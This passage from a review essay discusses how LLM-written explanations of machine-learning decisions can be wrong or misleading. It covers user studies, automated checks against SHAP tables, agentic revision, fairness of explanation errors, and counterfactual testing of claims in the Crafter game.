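These hallucinations would be less serious if readers could recognise them. Zhang and colleagues tested this in their 2025 study with 29 people, mostly university students. In one task, participants predicted the next move of the medic or engineer before and after reading an explanation. In another, they compared two explanations after seeing what happened next. In both tasks, they also marked anything that looked factually wrong.

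Participants predicted the next move significantly more accurately with explanations written from the decision path than with explanations written from raw pairs, the path's rules filled into a template, or no explanation. Their accuracy with explanations by a human expert was not significantly different. The rules alone were harder for people to use, so an LLM can add something useful to a tool's output when that output is good.

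Participants didn't significantly prefer the decision-path explanations to those written from raw pairs, even though they predicted worse with the raw-pair ones. In follow-up interviews, some admitted that a raw-pair explanation didn't match the strategy in front of them but liked it as much or more because it could have been valid for some other policy, even though it was meant to explain this one.

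The hallucinations that participants marked were also not significantly related to the actual ones. The data are too limited to be sure of Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that people can't reliably detect hallucinations. The odds of marking an explanation were 1.6 times as high when it contained a hallucination, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 10, which is consistent with quite good detection as well as none.

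The larger study in the 2023 version had a similar result, though. In it, 40 participants answered 1,106 questions about which of two explanations was more helpful. About half of the explanations written from raw pairs contained a hallucination, and participants found these no less helpful than the other half. Participants could see the later moves in this study, so they could have checked the explanations, but they either didn't notice the errors or didn't mind them.

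A smaller test in the same paper suggests why they might not notice. Ten people read explanations and could then question the LLM for five minutes. Like GPT-4, they often assumed that the medic and engineer would rescue first. They saw little use in asking questions when the policy did so, but found the questions helpful when it explored first. A false explanation that comes from the LLM's prior will look right to a reader who shares that prior, and the reader may only start asking questions when the policy does something odd.

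Asking the same LLM a follow-up question doesn't always help. The first version of the paper includes a conversation in which a user asks why a medic who was exploring had ignored a nearby victim. GPT-4 had already said, correctly, that the medic seemed to be prioritizing exploration. It then suggested that the observation might have missed the victim, or that the medic hadn't considered it, which "could be a flaw or limitation". The policy was following its rules exactly, but GPT-4 treated a deliberate strategy as a possible malfunction because it wasn't how a medic ought to behave.

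### Effects on people's decisions

Preferences and guesses about a game differ from real decisions, so the loan experiment by He and colleagues is a useful complement. Each participant judged ten applications before and after seeing the AI system's advice, which was right 70% of the time. Besides the four conditions already described, the experiment had a fifth, in which the scripted chatbot also commented on the features the participant had relied on. The table gives each group's average.

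| Condition | Final accuracy | Kept a correct first judgement when the advice was wrong | Adopted correct advice after a wrong first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 62% | 57% | 35% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 29% | 50% |
| Scripted chatbot | 67% | 23% | 60% |
| Chatbot with comments | 64% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-4 agent | 63% | 11% | 48% |

Explanations made people more willing to follow the advice whether it was right or wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and the differences in accuracy weren't significant. Every group scored below the 70% it would have reached by accepting all the advice. None of the interfaces helped people tell good advice from bad, which is what explanations should do.

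Several features of the study limit the conclusions that can be drawn from the 11% figure. Advice was right on seven of the ten applications, so each participant had at most three chances to resist bad advice. The GPT-4 condition was a follow-up outside the preregistered plan, so its result is exploratory. That result was significantly lower than the dashboard's 29%, but the reported tests don't show a significant difference from either scripted chatbot. The evidence that explanations increased over-reliance is therefore much stronger than the evidence that LLM-written text was worse than other kinds of conversation.

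He and colleagues also report that the GPT-4 group had a significantly worse "objective" understanding of the features than the groups with other interfaces. They measured this by asking participants which three features had most influenced their own decision, then scoring how closely the answers matched SHAP's ranking. The score is therefore an indirect measure of agreement with SHAP. A participant could score badly by recognizing that SHAP's ranking was false, or by understanding exactly how the model worked but judging the application on other grounds. The lower score still suggests that the LLM's text conveyed SHAP's ranking less well than a chart did, or persuaded fewer people to use it.

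### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that their results reflect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand something, here because an explanation is available. A person who has read a clear paragraph about credit history and income may feel that they know how the classifier works and stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Fluent conversation could strengthen that feeling without adding any understanding.

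Some of the data fit this account, since participants who thought they understood the system better, or found the explanations more useful, tended to rely on it too much. But these correlations don't show which came first. The GPT-4 group also reported slightly less trust in the system than the groups with other interfaces, though the difference wasn't significant. That is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that persuasive text raises trust, which then raises reliance. A direct test would be to ask people how well they understood the model and then check their answers against the model's real behaviour.

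Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* In their experiment, 42 people predicted hourly bike rentals with the help of a model that the researchers had deliberately weakened by training it on too little data. It had learned some implausible patterns, such as more rentals in high winds. The model was an Explainable Boosting Machine, which adds up separate contributions from the features and can plot each of them. These plots show parts of the model itself, so they don't depend on a separate attribution method that could be wrong.

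Both groups saw the plots. One group could also consult an LLM assistant with access to the model, while the other had a fixed set of written questions and answers. They practised on 16 examples, half of which the model predicted badly, and learned the true number of rentals after each. Then they made new predictions without help and answered questions about how the model behaved and where it went wrong.

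Both groups beat the model. Their predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model, and this difference was highly significant. They also did better than chance on the questions. But the LLM assistant made no measurable difference:

| Measure | LLM assistant | Fixed questions and answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | 101 | 98 | 121 (the model) |
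| Questions about the model's behaviour | 50% right | 47% right | 20% (chance) |
| Questions about where the model fails | 34% right | 31% right | 17% (chance) |

These comprehension scores are more informative than those in the loan experiment, because the right answers came from the model's own contributions or from a comparison with a better-trained version. They also show that people can improve on a model without understanding it well. Participants got about half of the questions about its behaviour wrong, and two thirds of the questions about its weak spots. They may have improved on the model by using common sense about cycling in bad weather, or by learning simple corrections from the feedback.

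The benefit can't be credited to either form of assistance, because every group had some assistance. Participants made only modest use of the help. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected only a large difference between the two. Kruschel and colleagues argue that a larger sample wouldn't change the result much because the observed differences were so small, but small differences in a small sample don't rule out a moderate effect.

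Together with the loan experiment, the result suggests that over-reliance isn't inevitable when people can talk to an LLM. The bike-rental participants knew from the start that the model was imperfect, saw its mistakes one by one, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions. Participants in the loan experiment had much less information for deciding whether to believe each piece of advice. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these conditions mattered, and neither checked whether the LLM's sentences were true of the model. Kruschel and colleagues plan a larger study that will vary the feedback, the plots and the type of assistance separately, and will include a group without assistance and a model whose workings participants can't see.

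## Is it enough that the text agrees with the tool's output?

One can check whether an explanation reports the tool's output correctly before asking whether it is true of the target model. People don't judge this reliably, even when they have the output in front of them. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues asked 9 experts and 11 laypeople to rate answers about loan and diabetes predictions, half written by an LLM and half taken from templates. For answers based on SHAP, the experts gave the LLM's text 2.35 out of 5 for factual correctness and the templates 4.55. The laypeople's ratings did not differ significantly between the two, and they preferred the LLM's text. The study was small, and even the experts often disagreed about correctness. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM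 Explanations* (2026) cites further evidence that such text appeals to people, an experiment in which general users found SHAP narratives more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93% of cases.

### Rank, sign and value

A program can compare the text with the tool's table instead. In the method that *How good is my story?* proposes, one LLM writes a narrative from a SHAP table, and a second LLM, which doesn't see the SHAP values, turns the narrative back into data. For each feature it records:

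- the rank, meaning the feature's place in the order of importance
- the sign, meaning whether the feature counted for or against the outcome
- the value, if the text states one

Fixed rules then compare these entries with the table. In the earlier example of the rejected applicant with large savings, the LLM might write: "The main reason for the rejection was a short credit history, followed by the request for a $25,000 loan. Savings of $15,000 counted in the applicant's favour." The applicant had actually requested a $20,000 loan.

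| Feature | Rank in table | Rank in text | Sign in table | Sign in text | Value in table | Value in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | 1 | 2 | − | − | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Credit history | 2 | 1 | − | − | 2 years | none |
| Savings | 3 | 3 | − | + | $15,000 | $15,000 |

The text contains one error of each kind: it swaps the top two features, reverses the effect of savings and misstates the loan. The score for each kind of entry is

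accuracy = (features whose entry matches the table) / (features for which the text gives an entry)

The narrative therefore scores 1/3 for rank, 2/3 for sign and 1/2 for value. Rank accuracy looks especially bad because a single swap misplaces two features.

The method depends on the second LLM reading the text correctly. *How good is my story?* describes two tests of this, with GPT-4o as the extractor. In the first, the researchers shuffled the SHAP values among the features before an LLM wrote the narratives, then compared the text with the original tables. The check flagged all 60 narratives. In the second, members of the research team wrote 60 narratives, and the check flagged 8. Seven of these contained errors or wording too ambiguous to interpret, and one was a false alarm.

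These are good results, but shuffling often creates several errors in one narrative, and such a narrative is easier to flag than one with a single wrong sign. The researchers also assumed that the 52 human-written narratives that passed were correct. More recently, in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) manually checked 100 extractions by another LLM and found 94 fully correct.

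Some sentences in a narrative, such as "a short credit history suggests poor financial discipline", have no counterpart in the SHAP table, so the table can't confirm or refute them. *How good is my story?* tries to assess these additions by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. When the researchers rewrote 47 such statements to make them less reasonable, perplexity fell for only five. But when they reversed the signs in the SHAP tables and had LLMs write whole narratives, perplexity did not rise consistently, and for two of the four LLMs it fell. The LLMs probably found plausible-sounding reasons for the false signs. Perplexity has no connection to the target model, so even a reliable score would only measure plausibility.

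### Asking an LLM for a grade

A simpler approach is to show an LLM the table and the narrative and ask whether they match. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o this way to grade SHAP narratives for accuracy, and also graded them for completeness and style. On 50 human-labeled narratives, GPT-4o's accuracy grades agreed with the labels 96% of the time, and it caught 15 of the 16 inaccurate narratives. But Zytek and colleagues had adjusted the prompt on the same 50 narratives until agreement was high enough, so agreement would probably be lower on new text. With earlier prompts, GPT-4o regularly missed errors in the direction of a feature's effect when the numbers were right. A fixed rule catches such errors easily once the sign has been extracted.

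The grader also had trouble with some new datasets. It marked a correct narrative about a poisonous mushroom as inaccurate, possibly because its safety training made it cautious. It failed every narrative in one set about PDF files, apparently because they used phrases such as "the larger file size" and the grader had no averages for comparison.

An LLM is in an even weaker position when it has to judge faithfulness to the target model without running it. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate the outputs of SHAP, LIME and three other methods on eight qualities, including faithfulness. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with people's ratings. For SHAP and LIME, the researchers also compared the faithfulness ratings with how much the target model's output changed when they removed the highest-ranked features, and found a correlation of −0.13.

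Removing features can produce unnatural inputs, so it is also an imperfect test of faithfulness. But most of the variation in GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings came from which method produced the explanation. GPT-5.4 may have been grading the method's reputation or format, since it couldn't check whether a particular output was right.

### Sending the errors back to the writer

Rank, sign and value checks identify which statement is wrong, so an LLM can use the results to revise its text. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, built a system that does this with up to four agents:

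- The narrator writes and revises the text.
- The evaluator uses an LLM to extract ranks, signs and values, compares them with the SHAP table by fixed rules, and reports which features have which kinds of error.
- The critic looks up the right entries and tells the narrator what to change. One version uses an LLM to condense these instructions, and the other follows rules alone.
- The coherence agent suggests improvements to the wording and order without seeing the SHAP table.

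The basic design has only a narrator and an evaluator. Two designs each add a different version of the critic, and the other two add the coherence agent to those. He and Martens tested all five designs with five LLMs on the same 100 narratives, 20 from each of five datasets about exam results, football awards, credit, diabetes and strokes. Each narrative described the four most important features in a prediction by a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. An older DeepSeek model had written four batches of narratives, and He and Martens started from the worst one to leave room for improvement.

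The table shows how many of the 100 narratives the evaluator still flagged after two revisions. The numbers in brackets are from a second version of the experiment, in which all five LLMs extracted the information and the majority decided.

| LLM | Basic | LLM critic | Rule-based critic | LLM critic and coherence agent | Rule-based critic and coherence agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 (1) | 9 (6) | 8 (6) | 28 (23) | 25 (20) |
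| GPT-5 | 6 (4) | 9 (7) | 10 (8) | 25 (17) | 24 (14) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 (15) | 5 (9) | 7 (7) | 21 (23) | 24 (32) |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 (7) | 8 (3) | 5 (8) | 47 (40) | 41 (39) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 (15) | 13 (7) | 12 (8) | 28 (26) | 35 (27) |

Claude with the basic design did best. Its evaluator flagged 30 narratives at the start, 6 after one revision and 3 after two, a reduction of 90%. This is three rounds by He and Martens' count, which includes the original text as the first.

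Claude and GPT-5 could work from the basic feedback because the narrator's prompt also contained the SHAP table, where they could look up the right answer. The other three LLMs did better with a critic. DeepSeek, for example, had 14 flagged narratives with the basic design, and He and Martens traced 10 of these to feedback that omitted the correct entry. An LLM critic had no clear advantage over fixed rules.

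The coherence agent made the text less faithful to the table. It sometimes suggested grouping all the factors in a person's favour, which put the features out of order, or reversing a feature's effect to match common sense. With Mistral and the LLM critic, rank accuracy fell from 90% to 75%. These designs also kept revising narratives that were already correct, which gave the agent more chances to introduce errors. Some of its advice was useful, such as deleting "slightly" from a description of the most influential factor. He and Martens judged the improvement in style only by reading examples, so it's hard to say whether it was worth the loss of accuracy.

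### Errors that persisted

In a run with the rule-based critic and up to nine revisions, most LLMs stopped improving after about two. At the end, the evaluators flagged 27 narratives across the five LLMs, but He and Martens judged that the evaluators had misread 23 of these, which were arguably correct. Words such as "slightly", "minor" and "modest" don't have a clear order, so an LLM may rank the features differently than the writer intended.

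The other four cases came from confusing instructions. In one example, a narrative listed the features in the right order but introduced the last one with "most critically". The evaluator correctly reported a rank error, but the critic told the narrator to reorder sentences that were already in order, and the narrator changed nothing.

Majority voting reduced extraction mistakes and helped four of the five LLMs in almost every design. It made DeepSeek worse, apparently because DeepSeek was the best at reading difficult text and the other LLMs outvoted it. In the Claude experiments, DeepSeek correctly read 13 of 18 narratives that the majority misread.

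Longer explanations were also harder to correct. When the narratives covered eight features instead of four, GPT-5's average accuracy after two revisions with the rule-based critic dropped from 98.9% to 94.0%, although DeepSeek's barely changed.

The 90% reduction calls for some caution because the same evaluator guided the revisions and counted the remaining errors. Although He and Martens reviewed the narratives that were still flagged, they couldn't practically check all those that had passed. For those, they relied on the earlier GPT-4o test, which had found no missed errors, even though they used other LLMs as extractors. They also counted a missing value as correct, which would raise the loan example's value score from 1/2 to 2/3. A narrator can therefore avoid a value error by writing "a large loan" instead of the number.

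### Who receives the wrong explanations

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five LLMs explain unfavourable predictions about credit, employment, school results and law school admission, using 100 cases from each of four datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct sign (whether a factor helped or hurt the person) 98.6% of the time and GPT-4.1 94.4%, but the much smaller GPT-4o-mini got only 71.2% right. In 86% of sign errors, the LLM presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them.

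These mistakes affected some groups more than others. In the employment data, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men were in this range, and GPT-4o-mini gave the most important feature the correct sign for 37% of women and 70% of men. Young employees had a similar disadvantage. Changing a young employee's stated age made almost no difference, so the errors came from the other feature values, not the age label.

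The random forests did not take protected attributes such as sex, race or health as inputs, and the LLMs' prompts included this fact. The LLMs still sometimes used these attributes in explanations. In the school data, GPT-4o-mini mentioned health in 28% of narratives for students in poor health and 2% of the others, and in nearly half of these mentions it claimed that health affected the outcome. Van den Bulck and colleagues caught this because they recorded mentions of protected attributes separately. The accuracy formula in *How good is my story?* leaves out any feature that isn't an input to the model, so an invented cause of this kind wouldn't lower the score.

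Claude added a disclaimer such as "your gender and race played no role in this decision" to law school explanations for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants. The disclaimer claims more than the evidence supports, because a model that never receives race can still use features that correlate with it. It also uses up part of the 250-word limit. Narratives with a disclaimer mentioned 11% of the features outside the top three, compared with 24% for narratives without one.

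Withholding the protected attributes from the LLM removed most of these mentions but did not fix the sign errors. Only the two most accurate LLMs, with the attributes withheld, showed no significant differences between groups, and the samples were too small to rule out minor differences.

### When the check is worth using

Comparing text with a table is cheap and automatic. Zytek and colleagues spent about 0.38 cents per narrative on writing and grading combined. The comparison doesn't require running the target model again, so an auditor who has only the SHAP tables can use it. A developer can run it before a user sees the text and show the original chart instead if the text fails.

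Small LLMs benefit most, since they make the most mistakes. A lender might still prefer one because it can run on the lender's own computers, which keeps applicants' data private. The lender could also avoid most of these errors by inserting the table's entries into a template, as TalkToModel does, but the answers would sound less natural. With a strong LLM, misreported entries are now rare enough that errors in the table itself may be the bigger risk.

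### A perfect score for a false explanation

Both *How good is my story?* and He and Martens assume that the SHAP table is faithful to the model. Suppose a classifier approves homeowners and rejects everyone else, and that in the data all homeowners have home insurance and nobody else does. The classifier never uses the insurance feature, but if SHAP preserves the correlation, it divides the credit equally between home ownership and insurance, as in the earlier two-feature example.

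An LLM might then write, "The model rejected the application because the applicant doesn't own a home and has no home insurance. Both factors mattered equally." The ranks, signs and values all match the table, so the text passes with a perfect score, even though an applicant who bought insurance would still be rejected.

Revising the text to match such a table can even make it worse. *How good is my story?* reversed the signs in SHAP tables, and the LLMs put between 15% and 31% of them back in their original direction, usually because the reversed version made little sense. For example, an LLM might write that scoring goals had helped a football team although the altered table showed the opposite. These corrections count as errors when checked against the altered table, so He and Martens's critic would tell the narrator to restore the false signs. The corrections aren't trustworthy either,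 because the LLM was only guessing from its prior. In the insurance example, rerunning the classifier with the insurance entry changed would show how that entry affects the prediction.

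## How can each claim be tested on the model itself?

Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), which Kim and colleagues published in May 2026, tests a draft by rerunning the target model on changed inputs before the user sees the text. It has six steps:

1. The agent splits the draft into atomic claims, which are statements that it can check one at a time.
2. It traces the evidence for each claim by going back through the tool results and noting what supports the claim, what contradicts it and what is missing.
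3. It plans up to three tests per claim. For each test it writes down which features to change, what the target model should do if the claim is true, and what result would count against the claim.
4. It runs the tests. Only faithful tools are available at this stage, so it can't go back to SHAP or an episode summary for support.
5. It labels each claim as refuted, corroborated or inconclusive. The prompt also has a label for partial support.
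6. It rewrites the explanation, and keeps, qualifies, corrects or removes each claim according to its label.

A single LLM, Qwen3-32B in the main experiments, writes the draft, plans the tests and judges the results. The target model's behaviour is the only outside check, so verification depends heavily on whether the LLM picks good tests and reads the results correctly.

### Splitting the draft into claims

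FAX's early steps closely resemble how researchers fact-check LLM text, though Kim and colleagues cite the philosopher Karl Popper rather than that work. A typical fact checker uses one LLM to break a text into short claims, then looks for documents that support or contradict each one. *FACTS&EVIDENCE* (2025), for example, searches the web for several pieces of evidence per claim and scores a passage by the share of evidence that supports it. FAX replaces the documents with runs of the target model. This is an advantage because a fact checker may find no document about a claim, while the target model returns a decision on any input in the right format.

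*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as one that can't be divided further without losing meaning, is faithful to the original sentence, can be verified, and makes sense out of context. For example, a draft might say "It collected wood because it needed a pickaxe and night was coming." This sentence gives two reasons, so it becomes two claims, and each has to name the policy and the state instead of relying on "it".

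*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that the method used to split a text into claims changes its fact-checking score, since it determines how many claims there are and what they contain. An explanation with one false reason and three obvious statements about the inventory would count as 75% correct but would still mislead its reader about the decision.

*MiniCheck* (2024) found no consistent gain in accuracy from splitting claims into two to four smaller ones and checking each against a document, which took two to four times as much computation. But an LLM can compare a whole sentence with a whole document at once, while a state edit tests one change at a time, so an agent testing whether the pickaxe or the approaching night mattered has to separate them.

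### Tools that report what the model did

Kim and colleagues define a faithful tool by the kind of claim it can settle. A claim is directly verifiable if there is some input on which running the target model determines whether the claim is true. For instance, the claim that the target model chooses *a* in the edited state *s′* is true exactly when

*a* = π(*s′*)

A tool is faithful if its evidence is something a single run of the model could show, and if it reports the outcome of that run. SHAP isn't faithful in this sense, because no single run of a classifier could show that −0.12 is the right credit for the loan amount.

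State edits are the simplest way to meet the definition. The tool takes the original state *s* and an instruction such as "set health to 9", creates the edited state *s′*, runs the policy on it and returns π(*s′*).

A counterfactual search works in the opposite direction. It starts from a result, such as any change of action or a particular action the user asked about, and looks for a state close to *s* that produces it. The search can use any shortcut or approximation to propose candidates, as long as it checks each one by running the target model. Kim and colleagues add that an accepted counterfactual doesn't prove a unique cause or a stable rule. The counterfactual also depends on how the tool measures closeness and which features it may change.

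The definition assumes that the model's decision depends only on the edited state, but some policies also have a memory. The expert players in *CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of research tools for Crafter, are recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. Deleting a zombie from the map wouldn't delete it from such a network's memory, so the tester would also have to decide what the memory should contain and report that along with the edit.

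Even without this complication, the guarantee is narrow. Most of the interesting claims in an explanation are causal, and no single run can settle them. The agent has to work out what else would be true if the claim were true, and test that.

### Choosing tests that could fail

Popper argued that scientists should try to refute theories, since one failed prediction can count decisively against a theory that no number of successful predictions could prove. FAX chooses tests by this rule. Its prompt tells the LLM to design edits that could falsify a claim as well as support it, and to prefer edits for which competing explanations predict different results. It also warns that passing a few tests doesn't conclusively verify a claim.

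The reasoning behind a refutation has two premises:

- If the claim is true, the policy will choose *a* in state *s′*.
- The policy does not choose *a* in state *s′*.

FAX rejects a claim when the model doesn't behave as the LLM expects it to if the claim is true. A faithful tool accurately reports what the model did, but the LLM's expectation may be wrong because it relies on the same prior that produced the claim. A wrong expectation can lead FAX to remove a true claim or keep a false one.

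Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, faced the same problem with scientific hypotheses. In their system, POPPER, one LLM agent designs an experiment, an LLM judge checks that it is relevant to the hypothesis, and another agent carries it out and returns a p-value. POPPER converts each p-value to a measure of evidence,

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

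and multiplies the results together. It accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of a false confirmation. A 5% risk requires a product of 20. In one example, the hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of an immune protein. A test of protein interactions found nothing and left the total at 0.5. A correlation across tissues raised it to 2.67, and a test of rare gene variants took it to 30.78.

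FAX has no control over its errors comparable to POPPER's. It doesn't need p-values for a single edit, because a policy that always takes its highest-rated action gives the same answer every time. But FAX tries to refute the claim itself, so weak tests could let a false claim through, whereas POPPER tries to refute the assumption that there is no effect, so weak experiments leave a hypothesis unconfirmed. FAX's instruction to remove unsupported claims helps only if the LLM recognises that the tests were weak. POPPER's guarantee assumes that every experiment is logically connected to the hypothesis, and Huang and colleagues rely on LLMs to make that approximately true.

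### The stone pickaxe, from draft to final sentence

Kim and colleagues give the example of a draft claim that the policy made a stone pickaxe because it prioritized gathering iron. Mining iron requires the pickaxe, but making the pickaxe requires only wood, stone and a nearby table, according to Hafner's rules.

The state, tests and results below are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose that the policy is next to a table with wood and stone in its inventory, and that there is iron in view. The agent might split the sentence into two claims:

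- The policy chose to make a stone pickaxe.
- It did so because it wanted to gather iron.

The recorded action confirms that the policy chose to make the pickaxe, but the evidence for the LLM's stated reason is much weaker. Perhaps SHAP attributed some of the choice to the square containing iron, and the LLM added the rest of the reason from its knowledge of the game.

To test the reason, the agent needs a rival explanation. The policy might, like Item Hoarder, make tools just to have more items. *CrafterDojo* describes an expert trained in a similar way, with an extra reward for every item gained, including pickaxes, and no penalty for the materials used to craft them.

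| Edit | Expected if it wants iron | Expected if it wants more items | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the wood | Does something else | Does something else | Not run |
| Replace the iron in view with plain stone | Probably does something else | Makes the pickaxe | Makes the pickaxe |
| Add a stone pickaxe to the inventory | Goes to the iron | Makes another pickaxe | Makes another pickaxe |

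Removing the wood is an obvious but useless test of the claim. A player without wood can't make the pickaxe, so a sensible policy will do something else whatever its goal. An agent looking only for confirmation could run this test, see the action change as expected, and declare the claim supported.

Replacing the iron is better but not decisive, because a policy might make the pickaxe now to mine iron it finds later. Giving the policy a stone pickaxe is more informative, because a second one wouldn't help it mine. If it makes another anyway, gathering iron is a poor explanation, and the agent can reasonably label the claim as refuted.

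With these results, the final explanation could read: "The model made a stone pickaxe, and it would have done the same with no iron in view. It also made another when it already had one, so needing a tool to mine iron doesn't explain the choice." Every statement here about the policy's behaviour comes from a run. The agent shouldn't replace the refuted reason with "because it wants more items", since two edits in one state are weak evidence for that. It could mention this reason as a conjecture, which fits the instruction in FAX's final prompt to be conservative with conjectures.

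If the policy had instead gone to the iron in the last test and turned to another task when the iron was gone, the claim would count as corroborated. But the tests would still support only a narrower claim than the draft's, such as "In this state, the model makes a stone pickaxe when iron is in view and it doesn't already have one."

### When either of two causes is enough

Testing one change at a time can also make true claims look false. Suppose a policy flees when its health is low or two zombies are near, and both conditions hold at the moment the user asks about.

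| Health | Zombies near | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Two | Flees |
| High | Two | Flees |
| Low | None | Flees |
| High | None | Carries on |

The agent correctly writes in its draft that the policy fled because its health was low and because two zombies were near. The agent raises the health and the policy still flees, so it rejects the claim about health. It removes the zombies and the policy still flees, so it rejects that claim too. The final explanation omits both reasons, although both were real. The agent would see their effect only if it changed both conditions in the same edit.

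Philosophers call this overdetermination. In an example from *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), several arsonists each drop a match, and one match is enough to start the fire. The fire would still have happened if any one of them had held back, but it would be odd to conclude that none of them caused it.

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan et al., 2020) applies two definitions from this literature to machine learning. A feature's value is a but-for cause if changing it alone changes the model's output. It is an actual cause if the other features can be set so that the output stays the same, but changing the value then changes the output. Low health is an actual cause of fleeing here but not a but-for cause, because changing it affects the output only once the zombies are gone.

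They illustrate the definitions with a model that has three yes-or-no features and outputs 1 when

0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ 0.5

If all three features are 1, the sum is 0.6. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers it to 0.2 and changes the output, so x₁ is a but-for cause. Setting x₂ or x₃ alone to 0 lowers it only to 0.5, which still meets the threshold. Testing one feature at a time would therefore make x₂ and x₃ look irrelevant, although setting both to 0 changes the output.

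The definition of an actual cause can also be too broad, because in a large neural network almost any feature might make a difference under some unusual setting of the others. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses a stricter version from 2015, which allows the tester to hold other variables only at the values they actually had. Under this version, the cause of fleeing is low health and the two zombies together, because that is the smallest set of conditions that has to change. This answer is also more useful for an explanation, since it leads to a sentence like "Either low health or the two zombies would have been enough to make it flee."

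There are at least three ways for an agent to reach this sentence:

- It can keep "low health or two zombies" together as one claim. Splitting it into separate reasons loses the "or", which breaks the rule that an atomic claim should keep the meaning of the original.
- It can edit both conditions whenever the separate edits fail. Two conditions have three possible edits, which just fits FAX's limit of three tests per claim. Three conditions have seven.
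- It can run a counterfactual search that is free to change several features. The closest state in which the policy doesn't flee has both high health and fewer zombies, so the search could find the pair without anyone suspecting it in advance.

The agent can keep the number of combinations manageable by considering only the reasons in the draft. Five candidate reasons make ten pairs, compared with 5,356 for all of Crafter's features. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) similarly restricts its search to a fixed pool of suspects. This restriction is risky when the draft mentions only one of two sufficient causes, because the agent won't test the other.

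The agent should also read the results for different claims together. Suppose that the policy flees only when its health is low *and* two zombies are near. Changing either condition stops it from fleeing, so both claims pass. But a user who reads "it fled because its health was low" might expect the policy to flee at low health even when no zombies are near. The edit that FAX ran to test the claim about zombies already showed that it wouldn't. The agent loses this information if it uses the result only to label that claim.

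*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* gives a related case in which testing a model through its inputs isn't enough. A lender denies Alice a loan because she is a woman, without checking her bad credit. If she had been a man, the lender would have checked her credit and denied the loan anyway, so changing only her gender or only her credit makes no difference. One can identify gender as the cause by changing it while holding the credit check at its actual result, which is that no check failed, but this requires control over a step inside the lender's process. An agent that can edit only the inputs would find that the loan is approved when both change, exactly as if the lender had considered both from the start. The agent would predict the lender's decisions perfectly but couldn't tell Alice that the lender never checked her credit.

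### Necessary and sufficient

Another test is to keep the supposed cause and change everything else. If the policy still flees whenever its health is low, whatever else is in the state, then low health is sufficient. This test would succeed in the overdetermined example, where changing low health alone failed. Mothilal and colleagues measure necessity as how often the output depends on a feature's value, and sufficiency as how often the output stays the same when the value does.

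They then used counterfactual searches to test the top-ranked features from SHAP and LIME on datasets about income and credit, and found that these features were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. On two of the datasets, changing features outside the top three produced more counterfactuals than changing any of the top three. The comparison is a little unfair, because having more features outside the top three gives more ways to change them. Even so, it was easy to reverse a prediction while leaving one of the highest-ranked features unchanged, so a high rank is weak evidence for a draft's claim that a feature is "the main reason".

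Necessity is the more common test, including for models without named features. *FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues) assesses an LLM's explanation of its own answer by contradicting the explanation's content and checking whether the answer changes. If the model has a second sufficient reason for its answer, the answer could stay the same even though the explanation was true.

### Edits that produce impossible states

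Running the policy on an edited state always shows what the policy does in that state, even if the state could never occur. In Crafter, mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe and tools don't wear out, so no player ever has a diamond without an iron pickaxe. A policy given such an inventory still chooses an action, but the situation never came up in training, so the choice may reveal little about normal play. SHAP has the same weakness when it breaks correlations. With a state edit, the reader can at least see the unrealistic input, whereas SHAP averages over many such inputs without showing them.

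One question in Kim and colleagues' benchmark comes close to this problem. It asks whether the model will craft a wood pickaxe again if it disappears from the inventory. Mining stone requires a wood pickaxe, so if the inventory still contains stone or a stone pickaxe, the edited state is impossible. The question is reasonable, and the test does show how the policy responds to that state, but a general conclusion about how the policy values wood pickaxes would be shaky.

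Kim and colleagues say the agent should mark invalid edits and impossible states as inconclusive. To do so, it needs a definition of which states are possible, and they acknowledge that experts must define these limits when adapting FAX to a new domain. In lending, for example, someone would have to specify that a 25-year-old can't have 20 years of work experience, and decide whether a higher income should come with a larger tax bill.

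They also advise treating an edit as inconclusive if it changes several meaningful things at once. Such edits are hard to avoid because every square of the map has to contain something. Replacing a zombie with water removes a threat, but it also blocks a path and provides a drink. Replacing it with grass changes fewer things. If the policy responds the same way whether grass or sand replaces the zombie, the response is more likely due to the zombie's absence than to whatever took its place.

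### Edits too small to matter

A small edit can leave the action unchanged even when the feature matters. If a policy in Crafter flees whenever its health is below 5, raising its health from 2 to 4 has no effect, and the agent might wrongly conclude that health is irrelevant. Raising it to 9, the maximum, would reveal the rule.

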